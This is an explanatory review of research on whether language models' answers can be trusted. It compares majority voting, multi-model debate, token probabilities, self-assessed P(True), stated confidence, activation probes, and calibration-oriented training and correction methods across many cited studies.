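Some systems let the models read one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote. Studies of these debates often compare their results with a single answer, which mixes the effect of discussion with the effect of counting several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these effects by having five copies of one model answer questions from seven tests, and taking a vote before any discussion and again after two, three or five rounds.

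With copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer was right 72.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote without debate was right 76.9% of the time. Nine versions of debate scored between 65.5% and 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer scored 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the debates between 56.7% and 69.9%. Debate beat the plain vote on some tests, but no version beat it on average.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each debater's belief is a set of counts. A debater with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then sees five answers from debaters with the same belief and adds them to its counts. On average three of the five are right, so its expected belief in the right answer becomes

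$$\frac{6+3}{10+5}=0.6,$$

the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never changes in this way a martingale. Individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but the movements cancel out on average.

The conclusion assumes that debaters only count answers. A debater that detected a mistake in another debater's arithmetic would not behave like this, and Choi and colleagues improved debate by making correct answers more influential than wrong ones. The experiments show only that ordinary debate among copies of small models adds little to majority voting.

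In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) kept the debate but varied how the models settled on a final answer. Copies of Llama 3 8B, each given a different expert role, either voted after discussion or talked until enough of them agreed. Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on three reasoning tests, with gains ranging from 0.2 to 26.4 points, while consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher on three knowledge tests. Longer discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy and more participants slightly increased it, which also suggests that separate answers contribute more to accuracy than discussion does.

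### Answer format and checking

Choi and colleagues found clear gains from majority voting among copies of one model, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found almost none. The kind of answer accounts for part of the difference. In Choi's seven tests, voting helped Qwen most on the two that require a number, raising its accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0% on arithmetic and from 87.1% to 94.0% on school mathematics. On the other five, Qwen gained only about 2 points on average. But Llama gained at least 5 points on every test, so the kind of answer doesn't explain the whole difference.

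*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why voting works better on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 20% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but the right answer will win a vote over many runs because it is the most common. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the votes. In either format, voting fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

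Voting also helps only if the answers vary usefully between runs. When Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had 50 copies of Llama 3 70B do multiplication, the majority answer was more accurate than a single copy's only when the copies wrote out their steps. A smaller Llama model reading heart surgery notes gained about 4 points from voting on two valve conditions but nothing on a measure of how well the heart pumps, where it was already right 94% of the time.

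The mathematics data in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues fit this account. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems and looked at cases where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses on MATH problems, depending on the model, but 20% to 63% on the harder AIME problems, where errors were more scattered. Liu's panel also gained most on AIME 2024.

Mathematics suits voting because a problem has one exact answer and many possible wrong ones, and other open questions with short answers can share that property. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead argue that pooling answers works in mathematics because a checker can filter out the wrong ones, and fails on questions where no checker exists. But neither self-consistency nor Liu's panel uses a checker to choose an answer, and researchers use the answer key only afterwards, to grade the result.

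Unlike a vote, a checker can accept a right answer that only a minority gave. On OlympiadBench, the panel chose a correct solution for 72.6% of problems, while a perfect checker would have chosen one for all 79.1% where a correct solution was available. The same limit applies to voting on programs. Liu had four models write programs, grouped those that behaved alike on a set of inputs, and took one from the largest group. The chosen program was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best of the four models. A system that could run the final tests would keep any program that passed, however few models had written one like it. For a question about a name or a date, the nearest equivalent to running the tests is looking up the answer.

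## How far one model's own confidence can be trusted

When nobody can look an answer up, the alternative to asking more models is to measure one model's confidence. The measure can come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's judgment of whether its answer is correct, a percentage it writes out, or the network's activations. Each of these can help separate true answers from false ones, but how well it works varies widely between models and kinds of question, and also depends on how the developer trained the model.

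### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a base model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, they train it to act as an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more common.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic's pretrained models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability that the largest models put on a letter roughly matched how often that letter was right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Good calibration also required showing a model the options before it chose, because otherwise an answer's probability is spread over its possible wordings. Including a "none of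 the above" option worsened both accuracy and calibration.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions stayed about the same. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

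Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a training text $x$. If the model gave too much probability to the texts it rated most likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce this loss, so pretraining should remove the mismatch in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. Rewarding pleasing or correct responses does not have this effect.

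*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this explanation by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned on example conversations with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. A third version, also trained on pairs of better and worse responses with a different kind of loss, was significantly miscalibrated. The study measured confidence over the meanings of sampled answers, and by this measure even base models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that is rarely right can be calibrated if its confidence is low.

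The chat format may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* examines whether instruction-tuned models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow that format. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

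### Token probabilities in a recent commercial model

Outsiders can't read the activations of most commercial models, but some developers reveal token probabilities. In 2026, Pawar and colleagues tested whether these could identify hallucinations by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their score combined the uncertainty at each token with the variation in confidence across repeated responses. Its AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 on summaries of financial texts, 0.72 on finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, and 0.81 on reading handwritten cheques. These figures are imprecise because each test had at most 200 examples. The score also had limited information to use, because OpenAI's interface revealed only one candidate for each token.

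Token probabilities are most useful when a model's repeated answers all agree, because there is then no disagreement to signal an error. In these cases, Pawar and colleagues found that 21% to 56% of hallucinations, depending on the test, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct response. A score unrelated to correctness would give 50%, so token probabilities helped considerably on some tests and not at all on others.

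### Asking a model to check its own answer

In Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, P(True) could separate a large model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model's probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained solved examples, and less so without them. Judging its own answers was harder than judging others' answers, because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible.

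Later tests on small open models gave mixed results. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with the probability of the chosen option, averaged over its tokens, on ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The table gives the AUROC of each score for some of the models.

| Model | Test | Option probability | P(True) |
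|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Qwen-7B's large gain on science questions was measured against a weak baseline. Summing the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, without averaging them, often gave a better score and needed no second query. The wording of the check also mattered. Describing the task as auditing an answer raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The test may have been unfair to the DeepSeek model, which normally reasons before answering, because Phalod read the model's verdict directly from the next token.

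In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) report another failure. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answer the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro and computed 16 P(True) scores per question. The scores were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.47. Of all the scored answers, 35.4% were right, compared with 32.1% of the quarter that the model rated most likely to be true.

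Sakai and colleagues attribute this result to their use of a very small model sampled at a high temperature. Averaging P(True) over eight samples raised the AUROC to 0.61, so the model's verdicts did contain some information. The result shows that P(True) needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it, but not that P(True) fails in larger models. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score would work better reversed, and finding this out requires questions with known answers.

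### Percentages that a model writes out

Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that post-trained models' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities. But stated percentages tend to be high whether or not the answer is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues asked the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for an answer and a confidence on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The model was right 39.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 90%. The AUROC was 0.54, so the percentages barely helped identify the wrong answers.

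Stated percentages are also coarse. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), they cluster on a few values, and right and wrong answers often get the same ones, even after training meant to improve calibration. If nearly every answer is given 90% or 95% confidence, a user has few possible thresholds for accepting answers.

### Reading the activations

Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, have produced some of the highest scores. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long factual answers. A second model with web search then labelled each name, date and citation as supported or not. The researchers trained probes on these labels to predict, as each token appeared, whether it belonged to a fabricated item.

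On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also adjusted the model slightly reached 0.90, while two scores based on token probabilities reached 0.71. On short trivia answers, the adjusted version reached 0.98 and the better token score reached 0.84. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, so good results on trivia may not carry over to longer answers.

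A probe trained on one model usually worked almost as well on text by another, with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04. This suggests that probes mostly detect general signs of fabrication rather than private information about the writing model's knowledge. An open model could therefore check a closed model's text, though it would have to process that text.

Probes with high AUROC values still miss many errors. The better probe caught 72% of the fabricated items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. In a long answer with 80 sound items and 20 fabricated ones, it would catch about 14 fabrications, miss about 6, and wrongly flag about 8 sound items. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to make models abstain on SimpleQA, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't ready for practical use.

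The labels have errors too. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items. The probes are meant to detect invented items, so they may miss a false claim about real people or places.

### Why tests reward guessing

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers grade them. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while an error and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday averages 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

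Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 60 of them correctly, and on each of the other 40 its best guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Guessing on all 40 adds 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which gives these expected scores:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess on the 40 | Abstain on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Guessing raises the model's score by ten points when wrong answers carry no penalty, but it also produces 30 false statements. If each wrong answer loses one point, guessing lowers the score.

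Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. This is the same rule that Wei and colleagues suggest for SimpleQA, written in terms of the threshold. A target of 75% requires a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2, which does not follow from its own formula.)

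Error penalties are an old idea, used in several national exams. The new element is stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a test can check whether a model abstains more when the penalty is larger. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call this an "open rubric" in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of their paper. They want existing tests to adopt it because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

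Pretraining leaves many facts that a model can only guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a base model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it would be guessing, but it will not if abstaining lowers the scores that developers care about.

This argument shows which behavior the grading rewards, but not how much of today's hallucination the grading causes. Developers can also resist the incentive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on many SimpleQA questions.

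### Training that rewards honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method, called RLCR, has a model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and then pays

$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

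$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

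With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding the correctness term removes that loophole, but it would not if a logarithmic penalty, another standard score for probabilities, replaced the Brier score. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would then get $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

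Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the necessary evidence from many of them. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. For the model trained on correctness, they also tried confidence scores from its answer tokens, from a linear probe and from a second language model trained as a classifier. The last two columns average the results on six other tests, ranging from trivia to mathematics.

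| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The first row is what one would expect if the model always stated 100% confidence. It answered 63.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so constant certainty would give an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The stated percentage did not affect the reward, so nothing in the training kept it accurate.

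RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 62.1%. The low ECE is weak evidence that the percentages were informative, because a model that said 62% every time would also have an ECE of almost zero. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence. The probabilities of the answer tokens were badly calibrated but ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's percentages did. RLCR's advantage was clearest on the other tests, where its AUROC was well above the other methods'.

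The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

The method has since proved harder to use than the formula suggests. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLCR reduced a measure of overconfidence on the 2024 AIME problems from 0.51 to 0.21, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on those problems and from 32.0% to 26.7% on programming problems. The reward doesn't favor worse answers, so accuracy presumably fell because a single training signal has to improve both the answers and the confidence. The study's own method separates the two, and it reached 41.6% accuracy on AIME with about the same reduction in overconfidence.

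Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that appear in the model's sampled responses, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. For each question, it samples several responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response states 92%, the Brier term cannot reward a lower figure.

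*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a training run that fits this explanation. Over 437 steps of training with an RLCR-style reward, a 14-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so the run shows only that calibration doesn't appear automatically. They had more success teaching the model to state the confidence estimated by a probe, which gave an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of questions used in training.

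Other 2026 methods change where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written percentage with a numerical output that training can adjust directly, and this method had the best accuracy and calibration in the paper's own comparisons on mathematics and programming.

### Correcting scores with labelled questions

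Someone who can't retrain a model can still correct its scores. The usual method is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$ first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A value of $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. One chooses the $T$ that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

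Suppose that, on yes/no questions, a model is right 75% of the time when it gives its answer a 95% probability. The odds should be 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Dividing the model's scores (logits) by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so the correction needs $T=\ln 19/\ln 3=2.68$. The same $T$ turns 80% into 63%. It doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

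Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment made post-trained models fairly well calibrated on several tests, so some of the damage from post-training is easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) presents a method that needs no labelled questions. It uses a small pretrained model as a guide to how confident the post-trained one should be. The method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

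A correction learned on one set of questions may not suit another. If the model in the example is given harder questions, on which its "95%" answers are right only half the time, the corrected figure will still be 75%. Phalod used a fifth of the questions to fit a separate temperature for each model and test. This is reasonable in research but impossible for a service that receives questions of every kind.

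Other methods that learn from labelled questions have the same weakness. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the classifier's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 on other tests, and the probe's rose from 0.10 to 0.38. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, it had some success picking out the arithmetic and programming questions that the model could answer, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

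RLCR's ECE also rose, from 0.03 to 0.21, yet its AUROC barely changed. Its percentages no longer matched how often its answers were right, but they still ranked the answers usefully. A user with new kinds of questions can therefore sometimes keep the ranking and correct the percentages, but needs some known answers to do so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as an incentive for calibration and not a guarantee, because the questions may change and training is never perfect.

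### Answers that are confident and false

Even perfect calibration applies only to groups of answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, 50 of them are false, and the confidence score can't show which. *DiCal* (2026), which presents another correction method, warns that better calibration may lead people to trust outputs that are still wrong.

Good calibration over a whole test can also hide poor calibration within it. Suppose a model states 75% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of the history questions and 60% of the law questions. If the test is half history and half law, the ECE is zero, but a lawyer who relied on the stated confidence would trust the model too much. A single temperature can't correct both subjects, because confidence needs to rise on history and fall on law.

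A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can produce the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then put the same questions in slightly different, natural-sounding prompts and collected the wrong answers. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. Certainty counted as high if it exceeded the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and that cutoff can be well below 100%. Most of the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the rates may differ in larger models.

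Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of these errors. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the confidence given to each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. With RLCR, the total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar tests, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

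A second model might expose other errors. Simhi and colleagues report that pairs of models overlap by only 9% to 16% in the questions on which they make these errors. But as they describe the calculation, the denominator includes questions that both models answered correctly, which would make the overlap low even if the errors coincided. The figure therefore doesn't show how often a second model would have caught the first one's mistake.

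## Experiments comparing agreement with confidence as a sign of truth

Asking a second model is a useful check on the first model's answer only if agreement between models separates true answers from false ones better than the first model's own confidence does. In experiments so far, agreement has usually done this better than the confidence percentages that models state, but not always better than their token probabilities. Agreement between different models can also work better than agreement among one model's repeated answers, though how much better depends heavily on which models are in the panel. None of these experiments compared a panel with a single model trained to report honest confidence.

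### How often a model agrees with itself on a wrong answer

Ding measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether its majority answer is right. In a graduate computing course, 53 students ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions from GPQA and AIME. They drew 50 answers each time they put a question to a model, for 265,000 in total. Agreement and correctness were always positively correlated, with rank correlations ranging from 0.20 for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for the mid-sized GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. Ignoring ties, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.87.

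Agreement worked better on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA, where every wrong answer is one of three options. The table shows the GPQA results when at least 80% of a model's samples agreed. The last column follows from the other three.

| Model | Majority wrong, all questions | Questions with 80% agreement or more | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
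| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% | 65% |

Accepting GPT-4.1's answers only at 80% agreement would reduce the error rate from 52% to 48%, a small improvement for 50 samples. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more than the mini version did but was no more accurate, so its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Ding suggests that post-training may be the cause, since it can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, so these errors were not due to chance in sampling or to one student's prompt.

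A smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models used 48 GPQA questions and ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Error rates at this threshold ranged from 20% to 50% across the models, and measuring a model's rate required questions with known answers. The rates are high partly because GPQA is hard for these models. If a model is wrong on 5% of a test and agreement is any guide to truth, its high-agreement answers will be wrong less than 5% of the time.

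Some of the agreement was about the option letters rather than the options themselves. Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling. Within each order, all 50 samples saw the same letters, so a bias against "D" could look like certainty about the answer. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into disagreement.

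### Stated percentages and token probabilities

Ding also compared agreement with two confidence scores on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. The fourth row of the table shows the result of averaging the three scores' rankings. The error column shows the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage, from the highest-scoring answers alone to the whole set.

| Score | Questions scored | Correlation with correctness | Average error under selective answering | ECE |
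|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with itself | 50 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of the rankings | 50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Agreement had the highest correlation and stated confidence had the lowest error, but the experiment is too small to rank them. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.05 to 0.57 for agreement and −0.10 to 0.49 for stated confidence. Stated confidence also had an advantage, because Ding could read a percentage for only 39 of the questions, and these were a favorable subset. The combined score's low ECE depends on how often the model was right. Rankings scaled to run from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, and GPT-4.1 mini is right on about half of such questions. On a test where it was right 90% of the time, the same scores would be far too low.

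Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison on a narrower task in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. They took six published causal graphs, which are diagrams of what directly causes what in fields such as medicine and ecology. For every pair of variables, they asked 12 open models whether one directly causes the other, using five styles of prompt, for a total of about 2.5 million queries. The smaller models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the larger ones 31 to 72 billion. They computed four scores: the share of models giving the same answer to one prompt, the share of prompts to which one model gave the same answer, the token probability of "yes" or "no", and the confidence the model stated as a percentage.

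| Score | AUROC, smaller models | AUROC, larger models | Brier, smaller models | Brier, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across models | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.149 | 0.139 |
| Agreement across prompts | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.176 | 0.127 |
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.354 | 0.346 |
| Stated confidence | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.364 | 0.320 |

Both kinds of agreement did better than both kinds of confidence. Among the larger models, asking one model a question in five ways worked better than asking five models the same way, although both methods used five answers. Changing the prompt may expose the same kind of false agreement that shuffling the options does.

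Kumar and colleagues report that none of the differences were statistically significant, but their test could not have found a significant difference with only six graphs. The smallest p-value it can give is $2/2^6 = 0.031$, and correcting for the six pairwise comparisons among four scores raises that minimum to 0.19. The lowest value they report is 0.19, so at least one score must have beaten another on all six graphs.

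The result for stated confidence is harder to interpret, because wrong answers tended to come with higher percentages than right ones. Overconfidence alone can't explain the Brier scores. The larger models were right 79% of the time, so they would have scored 0.21 by stating 100% every time, but they scored 0.32. Many right answers must have come with low percentages. Some of these percentages may have been estimates of how likely a causal link was, so that "no" with "10%" meant a link was unlikely but was scored as 10% confidence in "no". If this was common, the experiment is poor evidence against stated confidence.

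Stated confidence also did badly on a test without this ambiguity. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the confidence percentages stated by Google's Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.55 on SimpleQA, while its calibrated token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62. For nearly every model and question set in the study, stated confidence better predicted whether the model would abstain than whether its answer was right.

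Token probabilities are sometimes a better sign of truth than agreement. On four of the seven tests that Pawar and colleagues ran on GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, which is no better than chance. Their token-based score, described earlier, did better on all four. Part of the problem was that sorting answers into groups by meaning discarded informative differences between them. A measure that uses degrees of similarity instead of groups reached an AUROC of 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on handwritten cheques.

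The token-based score also measured consistency. Because only one candidate token was visible, the score's term for uncertainty between candidates was zero, so the score reflected only how much the model's average token probability varied between runs. A model can give the same answer every time while its confidence in the wording changes, and that change was a better warning than the answers themselves.

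Models also rate their own work poorly. Liu had Qwen3-235B score each of its 12 solutions to a problem from 0 to 10 for correctness, and returned the solution with the highest score. This did about 3 points worse on OlympiadBench and 7 points worse on GPQA than taking the most common of the 12 answers. The experiment tests ratings as a way to choose an answer, but ratings that can't pick out the right solutions would not be much use as a warning about wrong ones either.

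### Agreement between models or within one

Measuring a model's agreement with itself requires only more samples from that model, so a panel of models has to outperform that measure as well as a single confidence percentage. Till and colleagues compared self-agreement with panel agreement on 11 tasks, using 15 models of 6 billion to 141 billion parameters. They gave each method 40 responses per question, either all from one model or split evenly across a panel, and computed the entropy of the answers.

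In 586 panels of similar and fairly strong models, the panel's entropy had an AUROC 1.8% higher than its best member's entropy and 5.6% higher than the median member's. These are relative gains, so 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.764. The panel beat its best member in 92% of cases. The margin over the best member is small, but Till and colleagues chose that member after seeing the test results, which a user couldn't do. The panels all draw on the same 15 models and 11 tasks, so their results are far from independent.

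The choice of models mattered more than whether a panel was used. Across 1,000 random panels, AUROC averaged 4.0% lower than the best member's, and only 8% of panels beat their best member. Weak models often dissent from right answers, so including them makes disagreement a less reliable sign of error. One panel of weak models had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.69 for its best member, but its near-unanimous answers (those with the lowest entropy) were right more often than that member's. Someone who wants only a small set of very reliable answers might still prefer the panel.

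When Liu equalized the members' average accuracy, mixed panels gave better answers on AIME 2024, but the AUROC of their agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower than that of agreement within one model. The difference is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, but a better vote can lower the AUROC.

Suppose one model's samples are unanimous and right on five of ten questions, and split and wrong on the other five. Agreement then separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A mixed panel is also unanimous and right on the first five questions, but its split votes produce the right answer on two of the others. Accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, while the AUROC falls to 0.86, because two right answers now have the same level of agreement as three wrong ones. Accepting only unanimous answers would give the same five right answers with either the single model or the panel.

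Comparing AUROCs is therefore fair only if both scores grade the same answers. Till and colleagues graded each entropy score on the answers that its own vote had chosen. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, avoided the problem by scoring one model's answers in two ways. They measured how similar answers were in meaning. Let $S_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity between two answers from the model being checked, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and the panel's. The model's uncertainty by its own lights is $1-S_{\text{self}}$, and the additional disagreement with the panel is $S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{cross}}$. Their total score adds the two:

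$$(1-S_{\text{self}})+(S_{\text{self}}-S_{\text{cross}})=1-S_{\text{cross}}.$$

The model's similarity to itself cancels out of the total, which Hamidieh and colleagues present as a combination of two signals. The total therefore measures only how far the model's answers differ from the panel's, so the experiment directly compares a model's agreement with a panel to its agreement with itself.

Each score used ten responses per question, either two from each of five models or ten from the model being checked. All five models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models, the cross-model score had a higher AUROC than the single-model score on all ten question sets. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German, but small on school mathematics and TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for answers by GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for answers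 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested eleven other scores, including token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy, on Mistral-7B's answers. The cross-model score averaged 0.72, and the best of the others averaged 0.64. Other models also disagreed more with wrong answers than with right ones among the 5% of answers on which models agreed most with themselves, where a single model's consistency is least helpful.

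The gains in AUROC led to smaller benefits in practice. When a system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the best scores, switching from self-agreement to the cross-model score raised accuracy from 66.2% to 69.2%. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA. Misconceptions shared by all the models could explain the drop, though Hamidieh and colleagues point to the variety of acceptable answers.

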